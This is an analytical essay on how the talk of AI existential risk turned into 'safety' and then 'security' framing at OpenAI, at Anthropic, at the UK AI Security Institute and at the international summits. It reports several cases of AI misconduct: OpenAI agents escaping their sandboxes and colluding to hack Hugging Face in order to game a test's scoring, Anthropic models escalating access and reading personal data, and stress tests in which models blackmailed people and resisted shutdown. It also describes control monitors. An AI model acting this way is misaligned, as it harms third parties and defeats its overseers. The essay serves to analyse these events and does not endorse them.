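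In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and on 1 September the company declared that it did. Under the framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of what the model does, which takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also released a public version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited access to the model's full abilities to a small group of testers.

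An outsider could in principle check every step of this, but the steps are only loosely connected to extinction. A model with these skills could copy itself onto other people's computers and become impossible to switch off, but a criminal could also use it for ransomware, and the same threshold covers both. The threshold measures what Astra can do, not what it tends to do when nobody has asked for an attack.

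That gap became hard to ignore in July, when other OpenAI agents broke into another company, and OpenAI began to rewrite the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These changes moved the company's rules partway back towards the older concern soon after the break-in, so new evidence explains them better than a new audience does.

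### Break-ins described as faults

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes how the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their networks while looking for the answers to a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

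This is a small example of a claim in the argument about superintelligence, that access and resources help with almost any goal, in this case a test score. Nobody died, and OpenAI contained the agents, so this was not the lethal misalignment that El Louadi had looked for, but it is a precursor that should raise estimates of the risk.

In its August post, OpenAI named the break-in as one of two developments that "underscored the growing risks" of more capable systems. In November it drew a more technical lesson, writing that the incident showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment, and because that one layer of protection had failed, OpenAI would use several. Engineers can act on this lesson, but it concerns how the agents got out, not why hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for.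 The second question is harder, and OpenAI's new alignment requirements are so far the only part of its response that bears on it.

When Anthropic disclosed intrusions at three organisations in July, it said they had happened during misconfigured evaluations. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus describes four models that got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

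The part about assigned tasks is less reassuring than it sounds, because the machine in Bostrom's example that turns the solar system into a calculator is also pursuing its assigned task. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* similarly describes the lesson of the Hugging Face case as one about models breaking rules or bypassing safeguards "while pursuing assigned goals". The part about oversight matters more, because a system that hides from its overseers is much harder to correct.

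Incident reports are meant to describe what happened, so the absence of the word "extinction" from both companies' reports is not a sign that anyone is concealing a belief. If the misconfiguration led a model to mistake real targets for part of the exercise, that mistake would be enough to explain much of its behaviour. But a reader who knew of the danger only from these reports would think it was a problem of passwords and network settings.

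### Extinction as a risk to shareholders

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must give investors a prospectus that lists "risk factors", the things that could hurt their investment. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word it. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus later that month, and the company made the document public on 26 October. News reports quote its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

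The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The chart with Mills's article shows about 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 pages for its risks. Length is weak evidence of alarm, however, because lawyers have good reason to list everything that could go wrong, in case a shareholder later sues over something they left out. A professor who studies share offerings told CBS News that sprawling lists are common.

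In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes existential risk as a concern held "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

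Seven weeks earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had been much blunter. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as The State of AI reports, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger may have had no part in drafting the prospectus, so the contrast could reflect two people's views rather than one company rewording its own. Dario Amodei is a better comparison because, as chief executive, he has to sign the registration statement. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. None of the press accounts mentions a probability in the prospectus, so it looks as though securities lawyers translated the company's view into less blunt language.

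A prospectus also restates each harm as a risk to the company's business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, quotes a warning that if Anthropic's models advance faster than its safety measures, this "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Even an accident at another company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. A prospectus has to tell investors about such risks, so regulation oddly appears on the same list of dangers as the disaster it might prevent. Anthropic treats the question of whether its model Claude could be sentient in a similar way. IBTimes UK reports that the company lists public concern about consent and "digital slavery" among its commercial risks.

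Anthropic does convey the scale of the danger in one passage, where it warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This describes, in legal terms, a loss with no obvious upper limit, which is more informative than the word "existential" on its own.

News reports disagree about whether Anthropic's warnings about blackmail and resisting shutdown apply to today's models. Mills reports that Anthropic said AI models, including its own, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail and tried to resist shutdown. IBTimes UK says the concern is about future systems and that the company does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. The reports may draw on different passages. Mills's account fits better with a stress test Anthropic published in 2025, in which Claude resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario.

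None of this put investors off. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), the price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the offering raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. This strong demand is almost no evidence of whether investors believed the warning, because the risk of extinction should barely affect the share price. As thezvi points out, if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds perform identically, as does everything else a person could own. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance therefore has no financial reason to prefer another company's shares. The risk of a smaller catastrophe, with survivors who could sue, ought to lower the price.

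### Counting OpenAI's words

Comparing one prospectus with one employee's post cannot show a trend. The best evidence of a trend is *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a study of OpenAI that Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo published in January 2026. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count as one, and counted each concept by year. They also used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the articles that mentioned ethics or carried a safety label.

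These are some of their counts for the website:

| Word | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Wilfley and colleagues write that "safety" rose fivefold in 2023–2024. Their counts show a larger rise, to six times the 2022 figure in 2023 and almost eleven times in 2024. They do not say that they adjusted for the number of articles, and a company that publishes more will use most words more often. "Risk", "policy" and "trustworthy" also rose severalfold in the same period, as one would expect if much of the increase came from a larger number of articles.

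Mentions of "alignment" fell from 57 to 40, while mentions of nearly every other term grew. In 2022 "safety" appeared on OpenAI's site about as often as "alignment", and by 2024 it appeared 17 times as often. A larger number of articles cannot explain this change in the ratio, so OpenAI did shift towards the broader and more familiar term.

The rise of "safety" does not show whether OpenAI wrote more or less about existential risk. The corpus includes a commitment to child safety, and phrases such as "safety security committee" helped drive the count. The study gives yearly counts for nine concepts, but neither "extinction" nor "existential" is among them. OpenAI rarely used "ethics" on its website from the beginning, with no more than two uses in any year before 2024 and seven that year. The counts therefore do not support the conclusion that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and increasingly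 left the word out.

About 17% of 180 research publications contained some form of "ethics", compared with under 4% of the web articles. OpenAI may have adapted its language for academics, who expect the word. The difference could also come from who wrote the publications, since two of the three that used the word most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

The meaning of "policy" in OpenAI's public articles changed between 2017 and 2023. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, a policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next action. OpenAI's 2017 articles often used phrases like "policy gradient", a method for improving such a rule. When the word became common again in 2023, it appeared in phrases like "usage policy" and "policy proposals". The meaning changed because the articles had turned from training methods to rules for customers and advice to governments,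 not because anyone redefined the word. A simple word count would not have shown this change.

### What alignment came to cover

The meaning of "alignment" has changed less neatly. People worried about superintelligence used the word when thinking about systems far more capable than their makers. But in 2018 Paul Christiano, who shared that worry, was already defining an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants, which could apply to a system of any capability.

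In January 2022 OpenAI published *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which introduced a version of GPT-3 that the company had trained on people's ratings of its answers. The result was a better product. On the company's website the word went from 4 mentions in 2021 to 57 in 2022. Then in July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling systems much smarter than people, and called the task "superalignment". It needed a prefix to name what had been the original problem. (OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later.)

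Journalists adopted the broad meaning of alignment. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, from 2023, explains it as making AI systems do what people ask of them. The experiment in the article is about deception, which can persist in a chatbot that spends months doing what people ask. Hubinger's team was building a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether standard training would remove the deception.

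The instruction-following sense has since become somewhat less prominent. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and put "faithfulness to human intent" first. According to CNA, models should work out what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, not just follow instructions literally. This is closer to Bostrom's concern about the gap between instruction and intention, but it also makes OpenAI one of the parties whose intentions count. OpenAI said its models do not yet fully meet the standard.

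The word "alignment" widened to cover ordinary product behaviour but still kept some of its older meaning. There is a reasonable case for using one word for both, since a method that teaches today's models to respect people's intentions might be a first step towards doing the same with stronger ones. But the shared word makes claims of progress ambiguous. A company can truthfully call a model its best aligned so far because its answers are polite and accurate, while its head of alignment science says there is no plan for superintelligence. Hubinger had to add "for superintelligence" to make himself clear. thezvi thinks the prospectus exploits the ambiguity by treating alignment mostly as an everyday engineering matter.

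### From pause to pace

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so anyone could have seen whether a laboratory complied.

Six months later, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists what replaced it: a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. Press reports at the time said Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

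Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, a point also made in the debate over asking for less. This may be true, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 it had far more to lose. Tech Trenches puts the company's value at around $4 billion at the time of the promise, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts it at $380 billion in the month Anthropic withdrew the promise. The timing is consistent with the blogs' suspicion that money mattered, but equally consistent with closer competition between the companies.

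People at Anthropic kept asking for a slowdown. In June 2026, Marina Favaro, a researcher there, and Jack Clark, one of the founders, said that the world would benefit if companies slowed frontier development or stopped it for a time, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Ten days later it released a new version of Opus, one of its strongest models. The release was consistent with the essay, because the one step Anthropic had committed to taking alone did not limit its speed. Anthropic's prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases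 as "inherent to remaining at the frontier", Business Standard reports.

OpenAI uses the same verb, and now treats a pause as one kind of pacing. In November it wrote that it was "pacing" the development and release of its models, and gave as examples pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In a separate post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. It wrote that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision should depend on human control and informed democratic choice. It also called for international standards. This position is the closest either company now comes to the conditional pause of 2023, but it applies to something OpenAI says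 is not happening yet.

A promise to "pace" AI development is much easier to keep than a promise to "pause" it, because a company that trains even slightly more slowly than it could is pacing itself. Yet companies have stopped training more under the vaguer word. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that none of the executives who signed the 2023 letter followed its plan. OpenAI interrupted training more than once in 2026, though the Hugging Face incident explains that better than the choice of verb does.

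In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts by AI executives, published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence and scored how far each text treated technology as the superior answer to social problems. He found that the executives varied widely, but that a common tactic was to admit a risk and then propose more technology as the cure. Amodei's three requests fit this pattern badly, because evaluators, industry agreements and diplomacy are institutions. OpenAI's November post fits it better, because most of the protections it describes are technical.

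### Whether existential risk is an industry strategy

Kayser-Bril, who writes for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, goes further than Pérez-Urbina. In the 1950s, tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies use a new tactic, directing attention to enormous future dangers while regulators work on present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. In early 2023 the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. A warning about the end of civilisation made the present harms look small and implied that only the companies building the technology could manage it.

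As evidence, Kayser-Bril points to American and European policy documents of 2016 and 2021, which did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, and to what followed. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, within seconds, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they followed a secret plan.

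The sequence suggests a strategy, but its first step is weak evidence for one. The pause letter came from a nonprofit, and although Elon Musk signed it, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, which would be odd if they were running the strategy. Philosophers had also developed the argument about extinction two decades earlier, when there was no AI industry to protect. Companies can still exploit a worry they did not invent, but this history removes one reason to suspect them.

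The warnings have also contributed to regulation, which is an awkward result if the aim was to escape it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the safety chapter of the EU's Code all place duties on the largest developers because of catastrophic risk. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have done better to say its products were harmless, as the nuclear industry did in Kayser-Bril's own comparison.

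OpenAI interrupted training in 2026, accepted about 20% in extra computing for monitoring, and held back a finished model while its rivals released theirs. These measures are hard to explain as publicity. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and any firm in that position would fear lawsuits and regulators. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took the danger of more break-ins, a present harm, seriously. They fit poorly with a plan to talk only about the future, but they don't show what its executives believe about human extinction.

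Other facts support a narrower version of the charge. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge as its value climbed. It says that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, which is not much for a company that warns of existential risk. Critics have long suspected its motives. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to shut out the competition. Asked about such criticism in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he reasonably replied that some of his claims can be verified now and others will depend on the future, though nobody can check that answer yet.

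The most specific accusation comes from *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, which says that Anthropic lobbied against regulation and mostly did not support SB 1047. Samin writes that Jack Clark talks about alignment in public, but that in meetings with officials he differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on the existential risk from systems smarter than people, and that neither is honest with governments about the situation. If Samin is right, the companies talk about existential risk where it attracts idealistic recruits and leave it out where it might lead to a law. Kayser-Bril's theory requires the opposite, since companies can't distract regulators with a story they don't tell them. Both could be true of different years or companies. Samin gives no record of the meetings and tells readers to ask the officials themselves.

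## How government agendas moved from safety to security

If talk of extinction distracts regulators from present harms, as Kayser-Bril suspects, the effect should appear in what governments ask their own AI bodies to study. Britain is a good test case. One team of government researchers there had four names between April 2023 and February 2025, and when ministers chose the last one, they also ruled out work on bias. The US government replaced its own institute later in 2025, and the organisers of the international AI summits dropped "safety" from their titles. Some of these changes moved in opposite directions, although together they look like a single retreat from safety.

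### Four names in two years

The British government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. It was meant to be the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. Ministers also told Parliament that the taskforce would help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI". They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, gave it an initial £100 million, and had its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

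On 7 September 2023 the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), warns, for example, that models approaching human skill at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and that models that get better at biology could increase biosecurity threats. The report argues that a neutral body must run the tests, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

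Several of the taskforce's advisers worked in national security. The advisory board, listed in techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, included the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the chief scientific adviser for national security and a deputy national security adviser. It also included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) reported, the taskforce had 11 partner organisations working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and "deceptive behaviour". Deception by a model is one way people could lose control of it, so the taskforce was also concerned with loss of control early on.

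The AI Safety Institute succeeded the taskforce in November. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as saying that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". Bias was therefore part of the institute's public mission from its launch.

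### What Peter Kyle told each audience

Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, announced the institute's fourth name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. Within ten days the government had explained the change in a press release, a speech to the Munich Security Conference, a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. All four list chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, but they differ on other points.

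| | Press release, 14 February | Munich speech, 14 February | Written statement, 24 February | Letter to Onwurah, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and free speech | The institute "will not focus" on them | Staff are "not deciding what counts as bias" | The work "doesn't centre on" them; the department handles them elsewhere | The institute will not focus on them; the department handles them elsewhere |
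| Loss of control | No mention | A research topic; losing control "would be catastrophic" | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | Same as the written statement |
| Continuity with earlier work | The work "won't change" | The new name fits what most people would expect | The name reflects priorities the team has "always focussed on" | The name "better reflects the Institute's focus" |

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He then made one of their main points, that losing control of advanced AI systems, and of AGI in particular, would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". He listed how AI could undermine human control among the things his scientists wanted to understand, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

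None of this appears in the UK government's press release from the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A journalist who had only the release could reasonably conclude that ministers had dropped the subject. In Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, first published the night before the speech, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for "AI running amok". MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) instead described the same announcement as an expansion, with crime added to the institute's existing concern with "more existential risks".

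Writing to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, for its warning that risks might come from models as well as from the people who misuse them. He no longer used the words "catastrophic" and "AGI", and neither does the written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). One minister therefore used different vocabularies with different audiences within ten days, as we would expect if he were translating. Officials usually draft such texts, though, so some of the difference may come from having several writers. He kept his strongest language for a conference of diplomats and defence officials, who regularly hear about grave threats. A listener who plans for nuclear war may find a catastrophe easier to take seriously than a legislator who mostly hears about chatbots.

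Kyle also said in the speech that every model his institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks that evade its safeguards, yet he promised that the testing was "not a barrier to market access". If a loss of control must be avoided at all costs, some products should sometimes be delayed. The institute could find a danger, tell the company and share the result with allies, but Kyle had assured companies that a bad result would not keep them out of the market.

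### Whether security was always the focus

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected at once. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the remit. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI, and asked who would now deal with them. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told The Independent that if a government stops examining what data goes into AI models, it leaves those decisions to the largest internet platforms.

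The UK government had already given its account in the press release, where Hogarth, who was still chair, said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle went further in an interview filmed by Brooksl, where he presented the new name as a way "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

Much of the record supports the claim that the institute "always" focused on security. Its 2023 advisory board looks like that of a security body, and its first progress report took its examples from cyber and biological threats. But "always" is too strong if it means that the institute did nothing else. Meyer reports that it had addressed the manipulation of public opinion and the bias that AI might bring into transport or emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these topics. Kyle said that the work would not change and that it would exclude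 bias. Both claims can be true only if the work on bias had already become negligible. The call for grants suggests that work on bias was a small part of the institute's activity, and that ministers then ended it.

Kyle answered Birtwistle's question ten days later, saying that his department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to discrimination. Both programmes may be good, but it isn't obvious that either can replace the institute's working relationship with the leading companies, which let its staff test new models. On the day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of Claude in public services. The taskforce had justified its existence by the need for a neutral examiner, but its parent department now hoped to become a customer of a company the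 institute examined.

The new remit still covered present harms if criminals caused them, so the change was not a shift from present dangers to future ones. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which Kyle called "real, tangible harms, happening right now". Discrimination usually has no criminal behind it, since an employer may buy a biased hiring system in good faith, and a body that looks for hostile actors has little to say about that. The change therefore fits securitization better than it fits a preoccupation with extinction.

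Meyer also suspected a diplomatic motive. Donald Trump had returned to office a month earlier, his government opposed diversity programmes, and Britain seemed to be aligning itself with his position. The timing supports Meyer's suspicion, but a diplomatic motive better explains why ministers announced the exclusion of bias so prominently than why they emphasised security, since that emphasis already existed when Joe Biden was president.

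### Work on control after the renaming

Later evidence suggests that loss of control remained on the agenda. In a briefing for a January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library describes two of the institute's workstreams on the subject, citing a post the institute published in March 2025, less than four weeks after Munich. The control team designs and tests procedures to stop an AI system from undermining the people in charge of it. In one, a second AI system monitors the first and flags suspicious behaviour for humans to audit. The alignment team funds outside research into training methods that reward the behaviour people want. It especially looks for methods that need little human supervision, because people cannot check everything a very capable system does.

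The government also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to handle emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. In its July 2025 report, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers prepare containment measures in advance. The institute also kept measuring the abilities a model would need to evade human control, which suggests it was still interested in the risk, and in December it reported that some of them were improving.

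Two active teams, a budget for grants and an emergency study make it unlikely that this work shrank. Measuring how much it grew would require comparing the two teams' staff and spending with the institute's total, before and after February 2025, because the teams' share could fall if the institute hired more people to work on cybercrime.

The security frame may still have narrowed the subject. The House of Lords Library, following the International AI Safety Report, distinguishes active loss of control, where a system works against its overseers, from passive loss, where people stop overseeing it properly. Passive loss can happen because decisions become too fast or complicated to follow, because people trust machines too much, or because competitors who automate faster leave no time for checks. The two workstreams, as the Library summarises them, mostly address active loss, in which the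 machine is the adversary. Passive loss has no adversary and resembles the gradual transfer of power that American statutes also fail to cover.

### Washington, and the summits from Bletchley to Delhi

The United States had its own AI Safety Institute from 2023, before its executive branch renamed artificial intelligence itself. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced the institute, according to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). Britain's change to "security" kept part of the meaning of "safety". The American name contains neither word, and "innovation" describes something governments want to increase. Vice President JD Vance had given the reason in Paris that February. According to Meyer, he said that safety had been the theme of an earlier conference and that he had come to discuss AI opportunity.

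That earlier conference was the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments signed a declaration that warned of misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is recognisably the researchers' argument about misaligned goals in diplomatic language, though "issues of control" is vague enough to include minor faults. But another passage accepts that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether anyone intends it or not, and the signatories called it especially urgent to understand such risks better.

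Later declarations gave less space to safety. The Seoul declaration of May 2024 was for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", which made safety one of three aims. Its signatories reaffirmed their safety commitments and supported implementing an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Paris statement of February 2025 was titled "inclusive and sustainable artificial intelligence for people and the planet", and according to the House of Lords Library it dealt mainly with risks to inclusion and sustainability. Seth and Sankarapu describe the sequence as a move from "Safety" at Bletchley through "Action" in Paris to "Impact" in Delhi in 2026.

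Britain and the United States refused to sign the agreement in Paris. The United States objected to excessive regulation, though many observers thought the references to inclusion would have been enough to make it refuse. The British government said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national security. Kyle told Brooks that Britain had accepted most of the agreement, but that the problem of security in the most advanced systems "wasn't taken care of".

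So in a single week the international and British agendas moved in opposite directions. In Paris, social concerns took the place that extreme risk had held at Bletchley, while in London ministers removed a social concern and kept the extreme risks. Counting only how often officials say "safety" would make these look like the same kind of loss. The change in Paris is also evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe, once on a government agenda, pushes everything else off it, because extreme risk lost its place fifteen months after Bletchley.

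Seth and Sankarapu grant that each change had its own cause, but they see a common shift away from checking for catastrophic risks before companies release their models. That seems right about how the summits presented themselves publicly but wrong about the British institute, since they themselves list it among the bodies whose access to unreleased models has grown.

### Two words in English and one in Chinese

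Engineers distinguished safety (protection against accidents) from security (protection against adversaries) long before ministers did. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob to show that a method that works for one may be useless for the other. If noise on the line corrupts the message, Bob can detect the error with a checksum, a number computed from the message. But an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

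Under these definitions, bias and existential risk from misaligned systems are both safety problems, because nobody intends them. Security means protecting an AI system from people who would steal or sabotage it. The British institute fits neither definition well. For example, a terrorist who uses a model to plan an attack intends harm but may leave the model itself undamaged. "Security" in the institute's name means national security, a third sense that covers anything that gravely threatens the country, so a safety problem such as loss of control could stay on the list under a security label.

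The change of name is hard to express in Chinese because one word, *anquan*, has long meant both safety and security. Zhao (2026) complains about this in *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), which opens with the British renaming. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word familiar from guards and security arrangements, for security. His reason is practical. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified, and an attacker then installs a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. The attack is a security problem that defeats the safety claim. A reviewer told only of an *anquan* problem may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the company authenticates its updates.

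The same ambiguity affects diplomacy. When a Chinese official speaks of AI *anquan*, the word alone doesn't tell a foreign reader whether the concern is accidents, hackers, political stability or loss of control, and a translator has to choose one meaning. Two governments could sign a statement about "AI safety" while each understands the term differently.

Zhao borrows a rule from Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety arguments, who say that safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. Loss of control complicates this distinction. It is a safety problem because the system causes the harm, but the system also behaves like an intruder, searching for weak points and avoiding detection. The institute's control team therefore treats the model somewhat like an employee who is not fully trusted. So there is a decent technical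 argument for applying security methods to loss of control, regardless of what ministers intended.

Two months after the renaming, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) made a harsher criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accusing AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". In fields such as nuclear power, they write, safety means "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and society decides what is tolerable before engineers demonstrate that a system meets the standard. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. The strictest grade in the safety standard that the paper reproduces allows a protective system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without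 defining catastrophe or setting a numerical limit.

Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, argue that talk of an arms race with China and of "speculative" existential risks persuades officials to adopt AI quickly in defence and infrastructure, and lets technologists decide how many deaths are acceptable. They also reject general tests of what a model can do. Aviation authorities, they point out, certify a particular aircraft for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. Most of their evidence concerns the American military, and they mention Britain's institute only briefly, as another government body that relies on general tests.

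Birtwistle, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, feared that security would squeeze out fairness, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West think the new vocabulary is bad for security itself. They are persuasive about thresholds. Kyle found that every tested model has breakable safeguards. In a nuclear plant, the next step would be to ask how often the safeguards break and whether that is too often, but British ministers had set no limit for judging this. Khlaaf and Myers West are less persuasive when they dismiss dangers that come from a model's own behaviour as speculation. That position was defensible in April 2025 but became much harder to hold in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company without being told to.

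Their causal claim is also doubtful. People who fear extinction have often asked for slower development, and an official who wants to put AI into weapons quickly can cite competition with China and does not need Bostrom's arguments.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the editors of Nature have made a broader claim, that talk of existential risk as such diverts attention from harms AI already causes. In January 2025 Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of it from the press and reconstructed it as an argument with two premises:

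1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype about AI and more investment in it; technology executives who dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation; companies that frame public debate around future risks; and politicians who aim their bills at possible future developments.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

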